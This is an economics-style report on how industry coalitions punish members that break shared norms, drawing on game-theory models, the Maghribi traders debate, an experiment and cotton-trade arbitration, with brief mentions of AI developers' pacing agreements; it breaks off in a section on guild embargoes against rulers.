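# How industry coalitions punish members that break shared norms

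## How group punishment differs from bilateral reputation

Firms in an industry often live by norms, which are shared rules of conduct that they expect one another to follow. Courts either do not enforce these rules or enforce them too slowly to matter. An industry coalition is a group of firms that holds its members to such norms by penalising defectors, meaning members, or firms dealing with members, that break them. The penalty may be a fine, a suspension or the loss of a certificate, but very often it is a refusal to do business with the defector.

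Group punishment is an old practice. The Maghribi traders of the medieval Mediterranean shut out agents who cheated, and merchant guilds embargoed rulers who mistreated their members. Nuclear operators, chemical companies, clothing brands and browser makers have all tried modern versions. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, would need some way to deal with a developer that broke a pacing agreement, under which they would limit how fast they advance AI capabilities. The puzzle in each case is why a firm that was not harmed would give up business to punish another.

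Much everyday enforcement works through bilateral reputation, in which only the injured party stops dealing with the defector. If a supplier ships bad parts, for example, the buyer who received them goes elsewhere, and everyone else carries on as before. A multilateral sanction is a penalty that several parties impose on a defector, including some it did not harm. Wolitzky's survey of the theory, *Cooperation in Large Societies* (2022), gives the online marketplace eBay as an example. A cheated buyer leaves a bad rating, and the seller loses business from people who never bought from it. An agreement among firms not to deal with a particular firm is called a group boycott, which is also the term used in competition law.

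*The Evolution of Norms*, an article in the American Journal of Sociology, reserves the term "social norm" for rules that oblige unaffected third parties to punish violations. This report uses "norm" for any shared rule and treats whether third parties punish violations as a factual question.

### The deterrence condition

Suppose a firm can gain an amount g, once, by breaking a norm. Each of its trading partners is worth v to it per period, counting only what it would lose by switching to the next-best alternative. The discount factor d, a number between 0 and 1, is the value today of one unit of profit next period. A patient firm, or one that trades often, has a d close to 1. If one partner leaves for good, starting next period, the firm loses

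dv + d²v + d³v + … = dv/(1 − d)

Bilateral reputation with one injured partner deters the breach only if this loss is at least as large as the gain:

g ≤ dv/(1 − d)

When n partners leave, the loss is n times as large, and the condition becomes

g ≤ n × dv/(1 − d)

If g = 100, v = 4 and d = 0.9, one partner's exit costs the firm 0.9 × 4 / 0.1 = 36.

| Partners that leave | Loss to the firm | Enough to deter a gain of 100? |
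|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | No |
| 2 | 72 | No |
| 3 | 108 | Yes, narrowly |
| 10 | 360 | Yes |

A firm that risks losing only one customer would comply only if its discount factor, d, were above about 0.96, but a d of 0.72 is enough if it risks losing ten. The advantage of the multilateral sanction is that it can prevent breaches that no single customer could deter, because the firm is too impatient or the breach too profitable.

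The surplus over 100 is useful in practice because real sanctions are imperfect. If partners discover only some breaches, the threat of ten leaving still works as long as they discover more than about 28 per cent, whereas if only three would leave, they have to discover about 93 per cent. A coalition of ten can also let the offender back in and still deter the breach. Exclusion by all ten for three periods costs the firm about 98, just short of the gain, and a fourth period brings the loss to about 124. Wolitzky also describes work by Ali and Miller in which temporary ostracism, unlike permanent ostracism, gives members a reason to report honestly on one another's standing.

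Having more partners does not always make the threat of group punishment effective, though. The calculation fixes the gain from cheating at 100, however many partners the firm has. If the firm could cheat each of ten partners out of 100 on the same day, it would gain 1,000 and lose 360, and the threat would fail just as it does with one partner. Wolitzky traces this point to a 1990 paper by Bernheim and Whinston on firms that compete in many markets at once. When the markets are identical, everyone sees everything, and payoffs add up across markets, the gain from cheating and the harshest punishment grow in proportion. Pooling relationships helps when a breach in one puts many others at risk. A firm that skips a safety check saves the cost of the check once, whether it has two customers or two hundred, so in this respect safety is a good candidate for group punishment.

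Re-entry also weakens the threat, because a firm that can close and return under another name can never do worse than a newcomer, as Wolitzky notes of online platforms. Communities can respond by making newcomers trade on poor terms for a while, but this also hurts honest newcomers.

### When the breach hurts no trading partner

So far the defector has cheated a trading partner, but safety breaches often harm outsiders instead. A chemical plant might save 100 by neglecting its valves, causing a leak that harms people who live nearby. Its customers still get their shipments on time and its suppliers still get paid, so they have no grievance that would make them stop trading with it. The bilateral penalty is therefore zero, and the plant keeps the full gain of 100. The neighbours may sue or complain to a regulator, but they have no trade with the plant to withdraw.

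In practice the penalty may be slightly above zero, because a customer might worry that an explosion would interrupt supply or put its own name in the news. But these worries concern the customer's own business and may be unrelated to the harm to the public.

A pacing agreement would have a slightly different version of this problem. If one frontier developer raced ahead, its rivals would lose ground and might well consider themselves injured. But because they are competitors, they may buy little from the defector and sell little to it. If they had no business to withdraw, they would be no better placed to punish it than the plant's neighbours.

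Any private penalty for the chemical plant therefore has to come from uninjured members, the coalition members that the breach did not directly harm. If three of the plant's ten partners left for good, the breach would no longer be profitable. Suppose each of them earns 1 per period more from the relationship than it could earn elsewhere. Leaving for good then costs it 0.9 × 1 / 0.1 = 9 in present value. A partner that leaves alone gets nothing in return, because the breach has already happened, the damage fell on others, and losing one partner costs the plant only 36, which leaves it 64 ahead.

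Three partners can jointly boycott the plant at a total cost of only 27 and inflict a loss of 108. But each of the ten partners would rather that three others did it, and if all ten reason this way, nobody boycotts. The plant expects this and neglects its valves. It is free riding by breaking a norm that everyone else pays to keep. Leaving others to bear the cost of punishing a defector is called second-order free riding.

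Punishing a cheat requires more than giving up trade with him. In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) modelled the private commercial courts of medieval Europe and found that merchants are also tempted to leave two earlier tasks to others. The first is keeping track of who has cheated, which is a public good because it deters cheats from robbing other merchants, but it takes effort and nobody can see whether a merchant has done it. The second is documenting the fraud, which requires the victim to spend money for other people's benefit after his own loss has already happened.

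Witnesses may fear retaliation, which is worse than wasted effort. Wolitzky reports a study of eBay in 2006 and 2007, when buyers and sellers rated each other. Sellers tended to post their ratings shortly after the buyer did, especially when both ratings were negative, which suggests retaliation. In 2008 eBay changed its system so that only sellers receive ratings. A company thinking of reporting a large supplier's safety lapses faces much the same risk as those buyers did.

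### Why an uninjured member might punish anyway

The simplest motive is self-protection. A firm that breaks one norm may break others, so a partner that stays risks being the next victim. In the example, a 5 per cent chance each period of losing 20 wipes out the partner's profit of 1, and at any higher risk the partner does better to leave. Punishment then requires only that partners hear of the breach, not that they be public-spirited or organised. This motive is weaker when the breach reveals little about how the firm will treat its other partners. A trader who embezzled from one merchant will probably embezzle from another, but a plant that skimps on valves may still pay its invoices reliably.

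A coalition can also penalise members who keep dealing with the defector. In the basic model of Milgrom and colleagues, the next merchant to meet a cheat must punish him, even if the cheat never wronged that merchant, and a merchant who doesn't is punished too. The threat sustains itself as long as everyone expects it to continue. With the numbers above, any penalty over 9 should be enough to make a partner leave the defector.

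The charge may have to be larger, because the defector can pay partners to stay. Wolitzky describes a lending model by Karlan and colleagues in which a borrower who defaults on one lender can pay third parties to remain friends. Suppose the coalition charges 15 to any member that keeps trading with the chemical plant, and leaving costs a member 9. The plant can keep its ten partners by offering each slightly more than the difference of 6. It spends about 60 and keeps about 40 of its gain. At a charge of 19 or more, these payments would use up the whole gain. The coalition must also find out who kept trading, and someone must be willing to collect the charge, so members can still free-ride by leaving enforcement to others.

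Collective liability makes every member of a group answerable for one member's breach. Under the medieval community responsibility system, a creditor could pursue a debtor's fellow townsmen. The rule means that a breach also harms members it would otherwise have left uninjured. A member that would owe 20 for someone else's breach may be willing to spend 9 to stop it. But if it owes the 20 whether or not it helps punish the offender, it still prefers to leave the punishing to others. Liability gives members a stronger reason to punish when they can escape it by cutting the offender off.

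Access to a shared benefit can achieve the same result more gently, as with the private judge in Milgrom and colleagues' main model. Before a trade, a merchant may pay the judge to check whether the other party has any unpaid judgments. If the trade goes wrong, the victim can appeal for damages only if he made this check beforehand. The judge cannot force anyone to pay, but a cheat who refuses goes on the record, and merchants who check the record will not trade honestly with him. Each merchant checks to secure his own right to appeal, and these checks give the community the monitoring it needs.

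The arrangement can sustain honest trade even under fairly unfavorable assumptions. In one worked case, cheating earns seven times the profit of an honest trade, checking a record costs a third of the honest profit, and half the value of any assets handed over in settlement is lost. Traders still deal honestly if the discount factor is at least 0.9. In place of the judge, a modern coalition might offer insurance, access to a market or a trusted certificate, but only to members who join in sanctions.

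Finally, the law can compel members to take part in a punishment. A self-regulatory organisation is an industry body that writes rules for its members and disciplines them, sometimes with legal powers. Where it has such powers, a member that keeps dealing with an expelled firm may be committing an offence of its own. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's *Sustaining Cooperation* contrasts small groups, where members can watch one another and exclude cheats, with larger societies that rely on specialised enforcers. In its model, having an enforcer is not enough, because the enforcer gains nothing from punishing anyone if all cooperation collapses after a breach. The best arrangement in the model is for members to keep cooperating as long as the enforcer punishes breaches, and to withhold cooperation when it does not. The law can also deter group punishment, since competition authorities may treat a group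 boycott as an offence in itself.

### Kandori's model, and how punishment reaches the innocent

Members of a group can punish effectively even if each knows only their own experience. This is the more surprising of two results in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) about how much members need to know about each other.

Pei (2023), in *Lecture 16*, models a community whose members pair off at random in every period and each choose to cooperate or defect. Two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn 0. A member who defects against a cooperator earns more than 1, while the cooperator takes a loss. Nobody learns whom they are facing or what happens in other pairs. Each member cooperates until they see a defection, then defects against everybody for good.

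Suppose firm A defects against firm B in a market of eight firms. In the second period, A and B each defect against a new partner, so four firms have now seen a defection. By the third period, all eight may have. If A is patient enough, the prospect of ruining the market it has to trade in keeps it honest in the first place. But the punishment reaches A by spreading to everyone, so firms that never met A lose that market too, after defections by partners who were themselves victims.

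This is a bad way to run an industry, partly because members may not want to carry out the punishment. A firm that sees the first defection knows that nearly everyone else is still cooperating, so it may do better to absorb the loss and keep cooperating, which slows the spread. Kandori's result therefore requires a large loss from cooperating with a defector. Pei points out that in a big community, this loss would have to be implausibly large. A single mistake also ends all cooperation. Milgrom and colleagues, citing an earlier version of Kandori's paper, call the system "brittle".

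Ellison's 1994 solution, also set out by Pei, was to make the punishment milder. In each period there is some chance of a general amnesty, after which everyone cooperates again. This makes members more willing to punish, because their only reason to hold back was to slow the contagion, and there is less point in doing that if an amnesty is likely to end it soon anyway. The chance of amnesty has to be low enough that the original breach is still not worthwhile, and a suitable level always exists when members are patient.

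Wolitzky thinks these results make group cooperation look too easy. If each member has a small, independent chance of being someone who always defects, average payoffs in a large anonymous community fall almost to the level of universal defection, however patient the other members are. Knowing who one's partner is does not restore cooperation if any given pair rarely meets. Cooperation becomes possible again, under fairly mild conditions, if members can tell one another what they have heard about everyone else's standing.

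Group punishment also suffers when outsiders can't tell honest failure from defection. *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes* (Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2024) studies a community in which joint ventures sometimes fail although both sides did their best, and outsiders see only success or failure. It assumes that two partners never settle for a worse outcome when a better one is open to them both. If one honest venture in nine fails, cooperation breaks down completely once the extra gain from defecting reaches half the value of cooperating. Noise also harms fixed partnerships, but more slowly, because in a community defection spreads to innocent members as well. Fudenberg and Wolitzky conclude that community enforcement has the advantage when stakes are low. This is discouraging for safety norms, where the stakes are high and an accident is poor evidence of negligence.

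Kandori's other answer suits an industry coalition far better. Each member carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, which the community updates systematically. The community can then sustain any mutually beneficial outcome and direct the penalty at the firm that broke the norm. Updating the labels correctly is difficult because, as Wolitzky notes, a record of only a firm's own past conduct may not distinguish a firm that cheated from one that was punishing a cheat. Refusal to deal largely avoids this confusion, because a firm that expects honest treatment has no temptation to refuse the trade. This may be part of why coalitions favour it over more active forms of revenge.

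### Who decides what counts as a breach

Somebody has to assign a label, and the models above mostly rely on everyone recognising a breach on sight. Commercial disputes are seldom that clear. Buyers may disagree about whether a delivery two days late breaks a promise, and there is even more room to disagree about what counts as "adequate testing" of a chemical plant or an AI model.

*What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2011) models a seller who deals with two buyers and sometimes has the chance to save the cost c of proper performance by short-changing one of them. If the price is P, a buyer who boycotts the seller for one period takes away a profit of P − c. With a price of 100, a cost of 55 and a discount factor of 0.9, one boycott costs the seller 40.5 and two cost 81. Cheating saves 55, so the seller cheats if it expects only the injured buyer to boycott, and performs properly if it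 expects both to. But each buyer judges performance by a private standard that the other cannot reconstruct, so the uninjured buyer does not know when to boycott and the seller cannot tell what will provoke a joint response.

Hadfield and Weingast's solution is an institution that publicly classifies conduct as wrongful or not but has no power to punish anyone. They call the reasoning it supplies a "common logic", and their examples include English common law, village elders and the Archbishop of Hamburg. Both buyers consult the same ruling and boycott together.

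The ruling also gives the uninjured buyer a self-interested reason to join a boycott. Suppose the goods are worth 150 to each buyer, and an unrestrained seller would cheat each of them in one period out of five by delivering something worthless. A buyer then earns an average of 20 per period from an unrestrained seller and 50 from an honest one. Joining a one-period boycott costs the buyer 20. If the buyer stays out, it shows the seller and the other buyer that it no longer thinks the system is worth supporting. Deterrence then ends, because the boycott works only if both buyers join. The buyer would lose 30 in every later period, or 270 in present value, which is more than the 20 it would lose by joining.

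The motive depends heavily on the assumption that each punisher is indispensable. In the earlier example, three of ten partners were enough, so one partner's absence makes no difference and need not alarm the others. Having more punishers than necessary makes a sanction more robust against the occasional shirker but, for the same reason, makes shirking more attractive. A coalition with many members cannot rely on this mechanism alone and will probably need penalties, shared liability or benefits that members would not want to lose. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, still described how to stabilise decentralised collective punishment as the central problem.

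They argue that the classifying institution must have several qualities that people associate with law if buyers are to keep supporting it. Its rules must be general and stable, so that a boycott now protects a buyer against later wrongs. Its reasoning must be impersonal and its procedures open, so that a buyer with unusual needs can get them heard. Vague rules are especially harmful because if one buyer stays out of a boycott after reading the rule differently, the other may conclude that the boycotts are over.

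A boycott needs buyers to take part, so the rule it enforces has to serve them, but it need not protect the safety of anyone else. People who live near a chemical plant buy nothing from it, so they cannot boycott it. A coalition could keep a clear and stable norm and punish every breach of it, even if the norm does not cover harm to those people's lungs.

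## Merchants who shut out cheats: Maghribi traders and American cotton exchanges

The Maghribi traders were Jewish merchants from the Muslim West (Sicily, Spain and North Africa west of Egypt). By the eleventh century they traded throughout the Mediterranean, from Iberia to Constantinople. A merchant in Fustat (Old Cairo) who wanted to sell goods in Palermo could sail there with them, but shipping them to a trader who lived there and would act as his agent was far cheaper. The agent unloaded the cargo, paid the customs duties and bribes, stored the goods, and decided when to sell them, to whom and at what price.

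The merchant in Fustat could see almost none of this. An agent could report a lower price than he got and pocket the difference, or he could keep the goods. A merchant who expected that would never have sent them, so an agent needed some way to convince merchants of his honesty before the ship left port.

Greif (1993) argued in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* that the traders solved the problem by forming a coalition. Edwards and Ogilvie (2008) reject this account in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, but they quote Greif's definition of the coalition. By that definition, members hire only other members as agents and never hire anyone who has cheated a member. If a known cheat sends out goods of his own, other members can cheat him without damaging their own reputations. Shared religion and origin marked who belonged, and news of bad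 behavior spread through business and family ties.

### Why nobody hires a known cheat

An agent in Palermo who robs one merchant in Fustat therefore loses the business of all the others. In Greif's model, the merchants he didn't rob refuse to hire him because a known cheat is more expensive to employ. Their refusal doesn't depend on public spirit or on a penalty for merchants who break ranks.

Greif assumes that men who have cheated once are no more dishonest by nature than anyone else, but they have less to lose by cheating again because their prospects are worse.

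Harbord (2006), in *Enforcing Cooperation Among Medieval Merchants*, restates the model in a form that is easy to try out with numbers. Suppose an agent can gain 100 by cheating, the discount factor is 0.9, and an agent without work earns nothing. In each period, a job has a 20 per cent chance of ending through nobody's fault, perhaps because the merchant retires. An agent with a clean record then has a 50 per cent chance of finding new work in any period, while a known cheat has no chance because every merchant expects the others to refuse him.

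Now one merchant considers hiring the cheat anyway, at a wage W. If the cheat behaves, the job is worth V to him, where

V = W + 0.9 × 0.8 × V, so V = W/0.28

If he cheats again, he takes 100 and never works again. He stays honest only if W/0.28 is at least 100, so his wage, W, must be at least 28.

An agent with a clean record gets more out of the same job, because losing it by accident does him little harm. With these numbers, being out of work with a good name is worth about 91 per cent as much as having a job. For him

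V = W + 0.9 × 0.8 × V + 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.91 × V, so V is about W/0.116

and a wage of about 12 keeps him honest. The merchant saves 16 a period by hiring him and leaving the cheat unemployed. That saving is the merchant's whole motive, although its effect is to punish a man who never did him any harm.

The result depends on the accidental job losses. If jobs never ended by accident, both men would stay honest for a wage of 10, and the merchant would have no reason to prefer either. The result also requires enough honest agents looking for work, since a merchant who can't find one may do better to pay the 28 than to trade without an agent.

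Merchants' refusal to hire a cheat also depends on what they expect other merchants to do. If they expected others to hire him, his prospects would be as good as anyone's, the same wage would keep him honest, and nobody would have a reason to turn him away. The same model therefore also allows for a society in which merchants ignore wrongs done to others.

### The Genoese alternative

Greif thinks that twelfth-century Genoa was such a society. Its merchants relied mainly on bilateral reputation and on the law.

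In the example above, bilateral reputation would not have been enough on its own. If only the victim refuses to employ a cheat, the cheat has the same even chance of finding work as everyone else who is looking. Cheating then brings him 100 plus a good prospect of another job, so his current job must be worth about 550 to keep him honest, and the wage rises from 12 to about 64. A merchant who earns 100 a period without an agent and 150 with one, before paying the wage, would hire an agent at 12. At 64 he would work alone, unless a court could recover the stolen money.

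Greif attributes the difference to collectivist cultural beliefs among the Maghribis and individualist ones among the Genoese. A coalition can punish only people who want to keep dealing with its members. Greif also argues that the Genoese path did more for long-run economic growth because it encouraged legal and organisational changes that let strangers trade with each other.

### The dispute over the Cairo letters

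Almost everything historians know about the Maghribi traders comes from the Cairo Geniza, a room attached to a synagogue in Fustat. Jews put discarded writings there if they might contain the name of God, along with many ordinary business papers. The historian Moshe Gil published 818 documents about known traders. Most are letters between merchants and agents, but 55 are accounts and 26 are court documents.

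Edwards and Ogilvie use this evidence to argue that the traders had good courts. A Maghribi merchant would go first to a Jewish court, but he could also go to a Muslim judge, and traders sometimes recorded the same transaction before both. Jewish court officials could hand a debtor over to the Muslim authorities, who sometimes sent soldiers to make him pay. Harbord quotes a report about Joseph Lebdi, a trader who lost goods in a shipwreck on a voyage to India in the 1090s and "as is natural" faced many lawsuits when he got home.

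Edwards and Ogilvie also question how informal the business was. S. D. Goitein, the other leading scholar of the Geniza, called informal cooperation the main pattern of international trade, but said it usually went together with formal partnerships. These set out what each partner invested, how they would share profits and losses, and when they would settle accounts. Group punishment is also demanding, because news of a theft has to reach every member quickly and accurately. Edwards and Ogilvie conclude that none of Greif's examples shows that a coalition existed. In a later version of the article, they grant that some of the traders formed a network of trusted associates that helped to enforce contracts informally.

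Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, replies that he never denied that the traders used courts, but he thinks a court generally could not make a distant agent trustworthy before the agent received the goods. In all the secondary literature that Edwards and Ogilvie cite for legal disputes over agency, he finds four cases in Jewish courts and none in Muslim ones. He complains that they cite one of the four cases 13 times, under nine different references. In his view, courts supported the coalition by making misconduct public and helping to define it. They also dealt with debts and other matters that a judge could verify, which spared the traders some costly boycotts.

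Four lawsuits are not many, but Greif doesn't have much more evidence. Edwards and Ogilvie discuss five of his examples of collective punishment, and the argument over one of them depends on the meaning of single words.

Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem, was accused of embezzling a Maghribi elder's money. Greif wrote that merchants as far away as Sicily then stopped dealing with him, although nobody charged him in court. Edwards and Ogilvie object that Abūn's own letter mentions a court, that the rumour was about robbing the government, that an "elder" need not be a trader, and that the reproaches came from 315 miles away, well short of Sicily. Greif answers that *majlis*, the word translated as "court", could mean any hall or courtyard where people gathered, and that Abūn feared rumours might reach the government, which is different from having robbed it. Gil identified the elder's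 money as the estate of a Maghribi trader from Sicily who had died in Jerusalem.

Greif seems right that the accusation ruined Abūn's reputation. Abūn complained that nobody had been repudiated as he had, and that a former business associate, Hayyim, was ashamed to receive his letters. It is less clear that people with no grievance of their own shunned him. Hayyim had one, since Greif notes that the dead trader was his father. Another of Abūn's letters is better evidence that the shunning went further, because in it he writes that nobody "in these lands" would go into partnership.

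How Abūn's case ended is also uncertain. The historian Jessica Goldberg, whom Greif quotes, found that Abūn cleared his name but had little success in keeping or extending his network. In his 1993 article, Greif describes an embezzling agent in Jerusalem with whom the traders resumed business once he had compensated his victim. If this agent was Abūn, the two accounts of his return are hard to reconcile.

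Historians can tell from these letters that traders worried about their reputations, that an accusation could lose a trader business well beyond the original quarrel, and that traders also sued one another. The letters do not show how often traders chose each remedy, because people left papers in the Geniza unsystematically and no trader's correspondence survives complete. Edwards and Ogilvie now say that this uneven survival makes it impossible to measure how much the traders relied on law. Greif calls this a retreat from their earlier claim that the documents proved widespread use of the courts. He is right, but their point is fair, and it weakens any argument from the small number of surviving lawsuits.

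More letters might not settle the matter either. If the threat of exclusion worked well, few agents cheated and merchants had few boycotts to write about. In Greif's model nobody ever cheats, so an archive with no boycotts would be consistent both with his model and with there being no coalition. And a merchant who avoided Abūn may have been protecting his own goods rather than acting out of duty to the group.

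### Why the victim would dismiss his agent

Harbord accepts that the coalition existed but finds that the model does not explain why a merchant dismisses an agent who cheats him, only why other merchants will not hire that agent.

Suppose only the cheated merchant knows about the theft. If he dismisses the agent, he has to find another, whom he will trust because the wage of 12 makes honesty worthwhile. But the same wage would make the old agent honest too, as long as nobody else hears of what he did. If finding a replacement costs anything, the merchant does better to keep the thief and say nothing. Agents realize this and steal, so merchants who foresee the theft hire nobody, and the trade disappears.

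The difficulty goes away if everyone can see every theft, since the agent's prospects are then ruined whatever his employer does. Harbord doubts thefts were that visible. One trader told a correspondent the name of the person whose goods he was carrying and added that "no one knows this except myself". Another, in the middle of a lawsuit, wished his opponent had put things right and spared him from having to tell the Jewish communities of east and west about him. Greif himself says changing agents was costly.

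Greif had reported that the traders shunned a cheat only until he compensated his victim, but he left this practice out of his model. Harbord bases his answer on it. In the example, an agent who steals gains 100 but gives up his wage of 12, so he is 88 ahead, and the merchant demands 88 in compensation. The rest of the agent's career as a trusted man is also worth about 88 to him, so he is just willing to pay, and the theft has earned him nothing. If he refuses and loses his job, clearing his name in the next period costs him about 91.

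This gives the victim a reason to dismiss an agent who will not pay, if doing so produces a payment larger than the cost of finding someone new. The other merchants still refuse to hire the cheat because he needs a higher wage. The victim recovers only part of his loss, however. With a venture worth 150, he loses a profit of 138 and recovers 88 of it.

Compensation also lets a merchant make money by falsely accusing an honest agent. Agents protected themselves by doing important business in front of witnesses the merchant knew and naming them in their reports. A false accuser also risked his own reputation. Harbord assumes that other traders may cheat a merchant for one period after he makes a false accusation. Under that assumption and with the numbers above, false accusations are unprofitable if they are exposed at least 42 per cent of the time.

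Letting excluded agents return is especially useful when merchants make mistakes. If exclusion is permanent, the group loses an honest agent each time one is wrongly accused, and once enough agents have bad reputations, merchants run out of people to hire and cooperation collapses. Some evidence suggests that the traders did let people back in. One released an agent from a debt in return for 100 dinars and asked his correspondent to take note, which Harbord reads as a signal that others could deal with the agent again.

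Greif also simplifies by treating the agents as hired. The traders commonly served as one another's agents without pay, in what historians call formal friendships. Harbord builds a second model for this arrangement. In it, when compensation is available, a trader acting as an agent no longer has to fear that a false charge will end his career.

### Bad luck in the laboratory

Merchants must often have suspected honest agents of cheating. Hajikhameneh and Rubin (2017), in *Exchange in the Absence of Legal Enforcement*, note that the voyage from Egypt to Sicily could take anywhere from 13 to 50 days, that goods were damaged on the way, and that ships' captains pilfered them. An agent who reported a loss might have been honest or a thief. Hajikhameneh and Rubin ran an experiment to test how this doubt affects group punishment.

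They recruited 576 people for 24 sessions at an American university. In each session, 12 people acted as investors and 12 as agents for 12 rounds, and no pair met twice. Each player started a round with 10 francs, worth 50 cents. The investor could keep the money, which ended the round, or send it to the agent, which doubled the pair's total from 20 francs to 40. The agent then either split the 40 equally or kept it all. Even when the agent split the money, the computer sometimes wiped out the investor's half, so an investor who got nothing could not tell whether the agent had kept it all.

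That investor could then report the agent. A report left a permanent mark that every later investor saw before deciding whether to send. Reporting was free in half of the sessions and cost 5 francs in the other half. The chance of bad luck was zero, 5, 10 or 30 per cent. Combining these chances with the two reporting costs made eight versions of the game, each played in three sessions.

| Chance of bad luck | Investors who sent (reporting free / costly) | Agents who split (free / costly) | Average francs per person per round (free / costly) |
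|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78% / 64% | 89% / 81% | 17.82 / 16.25 |
| 5% | 66% / 68% | 73% / 72% | 16.30 / 16.48 |
| 10% | 47% / 50% | 58% / 52% | 14.49 / 14.62 |
| 30% | 41% / 44% | 59% / 56% | 13.31 / 13.50 |

Investors sent money to 1,555 of the 1,908 unmarked agents they met (81 per cent), but to only 28 per cent of the marked ones. They refused marked agents largely to protect themselves, as in Greif's model. Sending money is profitable only if the agent splits it at least half the time, and a marked agent has no reputation left to protect by splitting it.

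Reporting an agent cost an investor 5 francs and protected only other people, because the investor never met that agent again. Many investors still reported, and marked agents made up 45 per cent of the agents investors met. But when there was no bad luck, charging for reports cut the share of investors who sent money from 78 to 64 per cent and the share of agents who split the proceeds from 89 to 81 per cent.

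When reporting was costly, average earnings were practically the same with no bad luck (16.25 francs) as with a 5 per cent chance of it (16.48 francs), even though the computer destroyed some of the money in the second case. Hajikhameneh and Rubin draw most attention to this comparison. Investors were more willing to trust marked agents when bad luck was possible, presumably because a mark might then reflect misfortune, and the extra trade made up for the losses.

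Marked agents did not split more often in return for the trust, so they gained and the investors lost. When reporting was costly and the chance of bad luck was 10 per cent, investors averaged 9.40 francs a round, less than the 10 they would have had by never trading. A merchant with real money at stake would presumably have stopped sooner. The marks in the experiment were also permanent, which should discourage reporting by Ali and Miller's reasoning. A Maghribi agent, by contrast, could apparently clear his name by paying.

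### A judge who keeps the record

The experimenters gave every investor a free and accurate list of reported agents, whereas the Maghribis had to share such reports by letter. A larger or more scattered group needs somebody to keep a list.

At the Champagne fairs of the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, merchants from distant regions often sold from samples and promised to deliver the rest later. If these goods were poor, the seller might be hundreds of miles away, where fair officials had no power over him or his property. The private judge in the model by Milgrom and colleagues, described earlier, addresses this problem by keeping a record of unpaid judgments.

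The judge makes information much easier to get. A careful merchant can ask him about a new partner instead of finding out whom that partner has dealt with before, tracking those people down and questioning them. The merchant doesn't need to know anything about the quarrel behind a judgment. Someone who cheated but has since paid has no unpaid judgment against him, so the system includes the way back that Harbord describes.

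Damages must cost the cheat at least as much as he gained by cheating, and the victim must receive at least what it cost him to complain. But if they cost the cheat more than his future trade at the fairs is worth, he will leave and pay nothing.

In the earlier example, where cheating brings seven times the honest profit, only one size of judgment meets all these conditions. If the honest profit is 1, the extra gain from cheating is 6, so paying the judgment must cost the cheat at least 6 to deter him. Each future trade is worth two-thirds after the cost of checking records, and at a discount factor of 0.9 all future trade is worth 2/3 × 0.9/0.1 = 6, so he will pay no more than 6 to keep trading. Half of that is lost when he turns his assets into payment, and the victim receives 3, which just covers the cost of bringing the complaint. If merchants traded any less often, future trade would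 be worth less than 6 and the cheat would refuse to pay.

A judge with so much power over reputations might threaten to damage an honest merchant's name unless the merchant paid him. Milgrom and colleagues argue that a judge who abused his position this way could lose a valuable business. They show that the system can survive some such threats, but they do not try to cover every form of bribery and extortion.

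### Arbitration in the cotton trade

The American cotton industry has run a similar system since the mid-1800s. According to *Private Commercial Law in the Cotton Industry* (Bernstein 2001), the industry has almost entirely opted out of the public legal system. When merchants sell American cotton to one another or to textile mills, they mostly use contract rules the trade drafted itself, and they take disputes to tribunals of merchants instead of to court.

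The arbitrators work quickly and cheaply and explain their decisions in written opinions. These opinions serve the function that Hadfield and Weingast assign to a classifying institution, because the whole trade can learn from them what counts as a breach. Bernstein reports that firms generally comply with the awards promptly, and that the system has survived extreme price swings and large changes in the surrounding public law.

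A firm that loses in arbitration has good reason to pay. According to Hajikhameneh and Rubin's summary of Bernstein's findings, the industry has an active trade press and sends round circulars naming firms that refuse to arbitrate. These circulars serve the same purpose as the Maghribi traders' letters, but the victim does not have to persuade distant merchants that his account is true.

A merchant who sees a firm named in a circular has a selfish reason to avoid it. If their deal goes wrong, the firm may ignore the tribunal again, and he will have to sue or write off the loss. Refusing to deal costs him the profit on one sale, which should be small if other firms are offering similar cotton. He might instead agree to deal but insist on payment in advance, which would still make business harder for the firm.

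Expulsion is a heavier penalty, because it cuts a firm off from the organisation as well as from the merchants who are wary of it. Hajikhameneh and Rubin give the example of the diamond trade, which Bernstein studied earlier. Its trading clubs, called bourses, pass news of arbitration decisions to every other bourse in a world federation, and they can suspend or expel members who break their agreements. An exchange could also order its members not to deal with an expelled firm, but it would then have to consider competition law.

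These arrangements also reduce the problem of telling bad luck from bad faith. When a buyer complains about a shipment of cotton, an inspector can establish whether it matched the contract. But as Bernstein points out, the inspector cannot tell whether the seller sent the wrong cotton on purpose, or whether the buyer honestly believed it was wrong. If merchants boycotted every seller whose cotton failed inspection, they would punish many honest mistakes. Instead, a seller who has made a mistake can pay the award and carry on trading. A firm's name goes into the circular for refusing to arbitrate, which is hard to do by accident.

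The tribunals arbitrate disputes over cotton contracts, so they do little to protect a farm worker harmed by pesticide, who has no such contract. A customers' boycott likewise does little to protect people who live near a chemical plant.

Even within the trade, the threat of a circular depends on how much a firm needs the goodwill of established merchants. Cotton Grower's *Harmonization of Rules in International Cotton Trade* complained during a severe downturn that textile production in developing countries had grown faster than the habit of honouring contracts and arbitration awards. This is a trade magazine's view of its readers' customers, so it may be one-sided, but it is plausible that a new mill with many possible suppliers has less to fear from a circular than an old one that has dealt with the same merchants for decades. Hajikhameneh and Rubin cite research by Barak Richman, who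 found that trust had also eroded among diamond dealers, making them less able to trade on reputation.

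## Merchant guild embargoes against rulers

Merchants can punish a merchant who cheats them by withholding their goodwill, which he usually needs to earn a living. A medieval ruler was harder to punish because, although foreign merchants paid him taxes, he controlled the soldiers and courts in his ports. He could seize a visitor's cargo or let his own subjects do so. In or shortly before 1241, a Flemish merchant in Boston, England, accused an English trader of not repaying a loan. English merchants broke into the Flemings' lodgings, beat them, put the lender and five others in the stocks, and stole their silver cups.

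This insecurity hurt rulers too. King Edward I observed in 1283 that many foreign merchants were staying away from England, and that this harmed the whole kingdom. A ruler could promise to protect visiting merchants, but once they had come, he could profit by breaking the promise to some of them. Economists call this a commitment problem. The ruler would have been better off if he could bind himself, but no court could hold him to his word.

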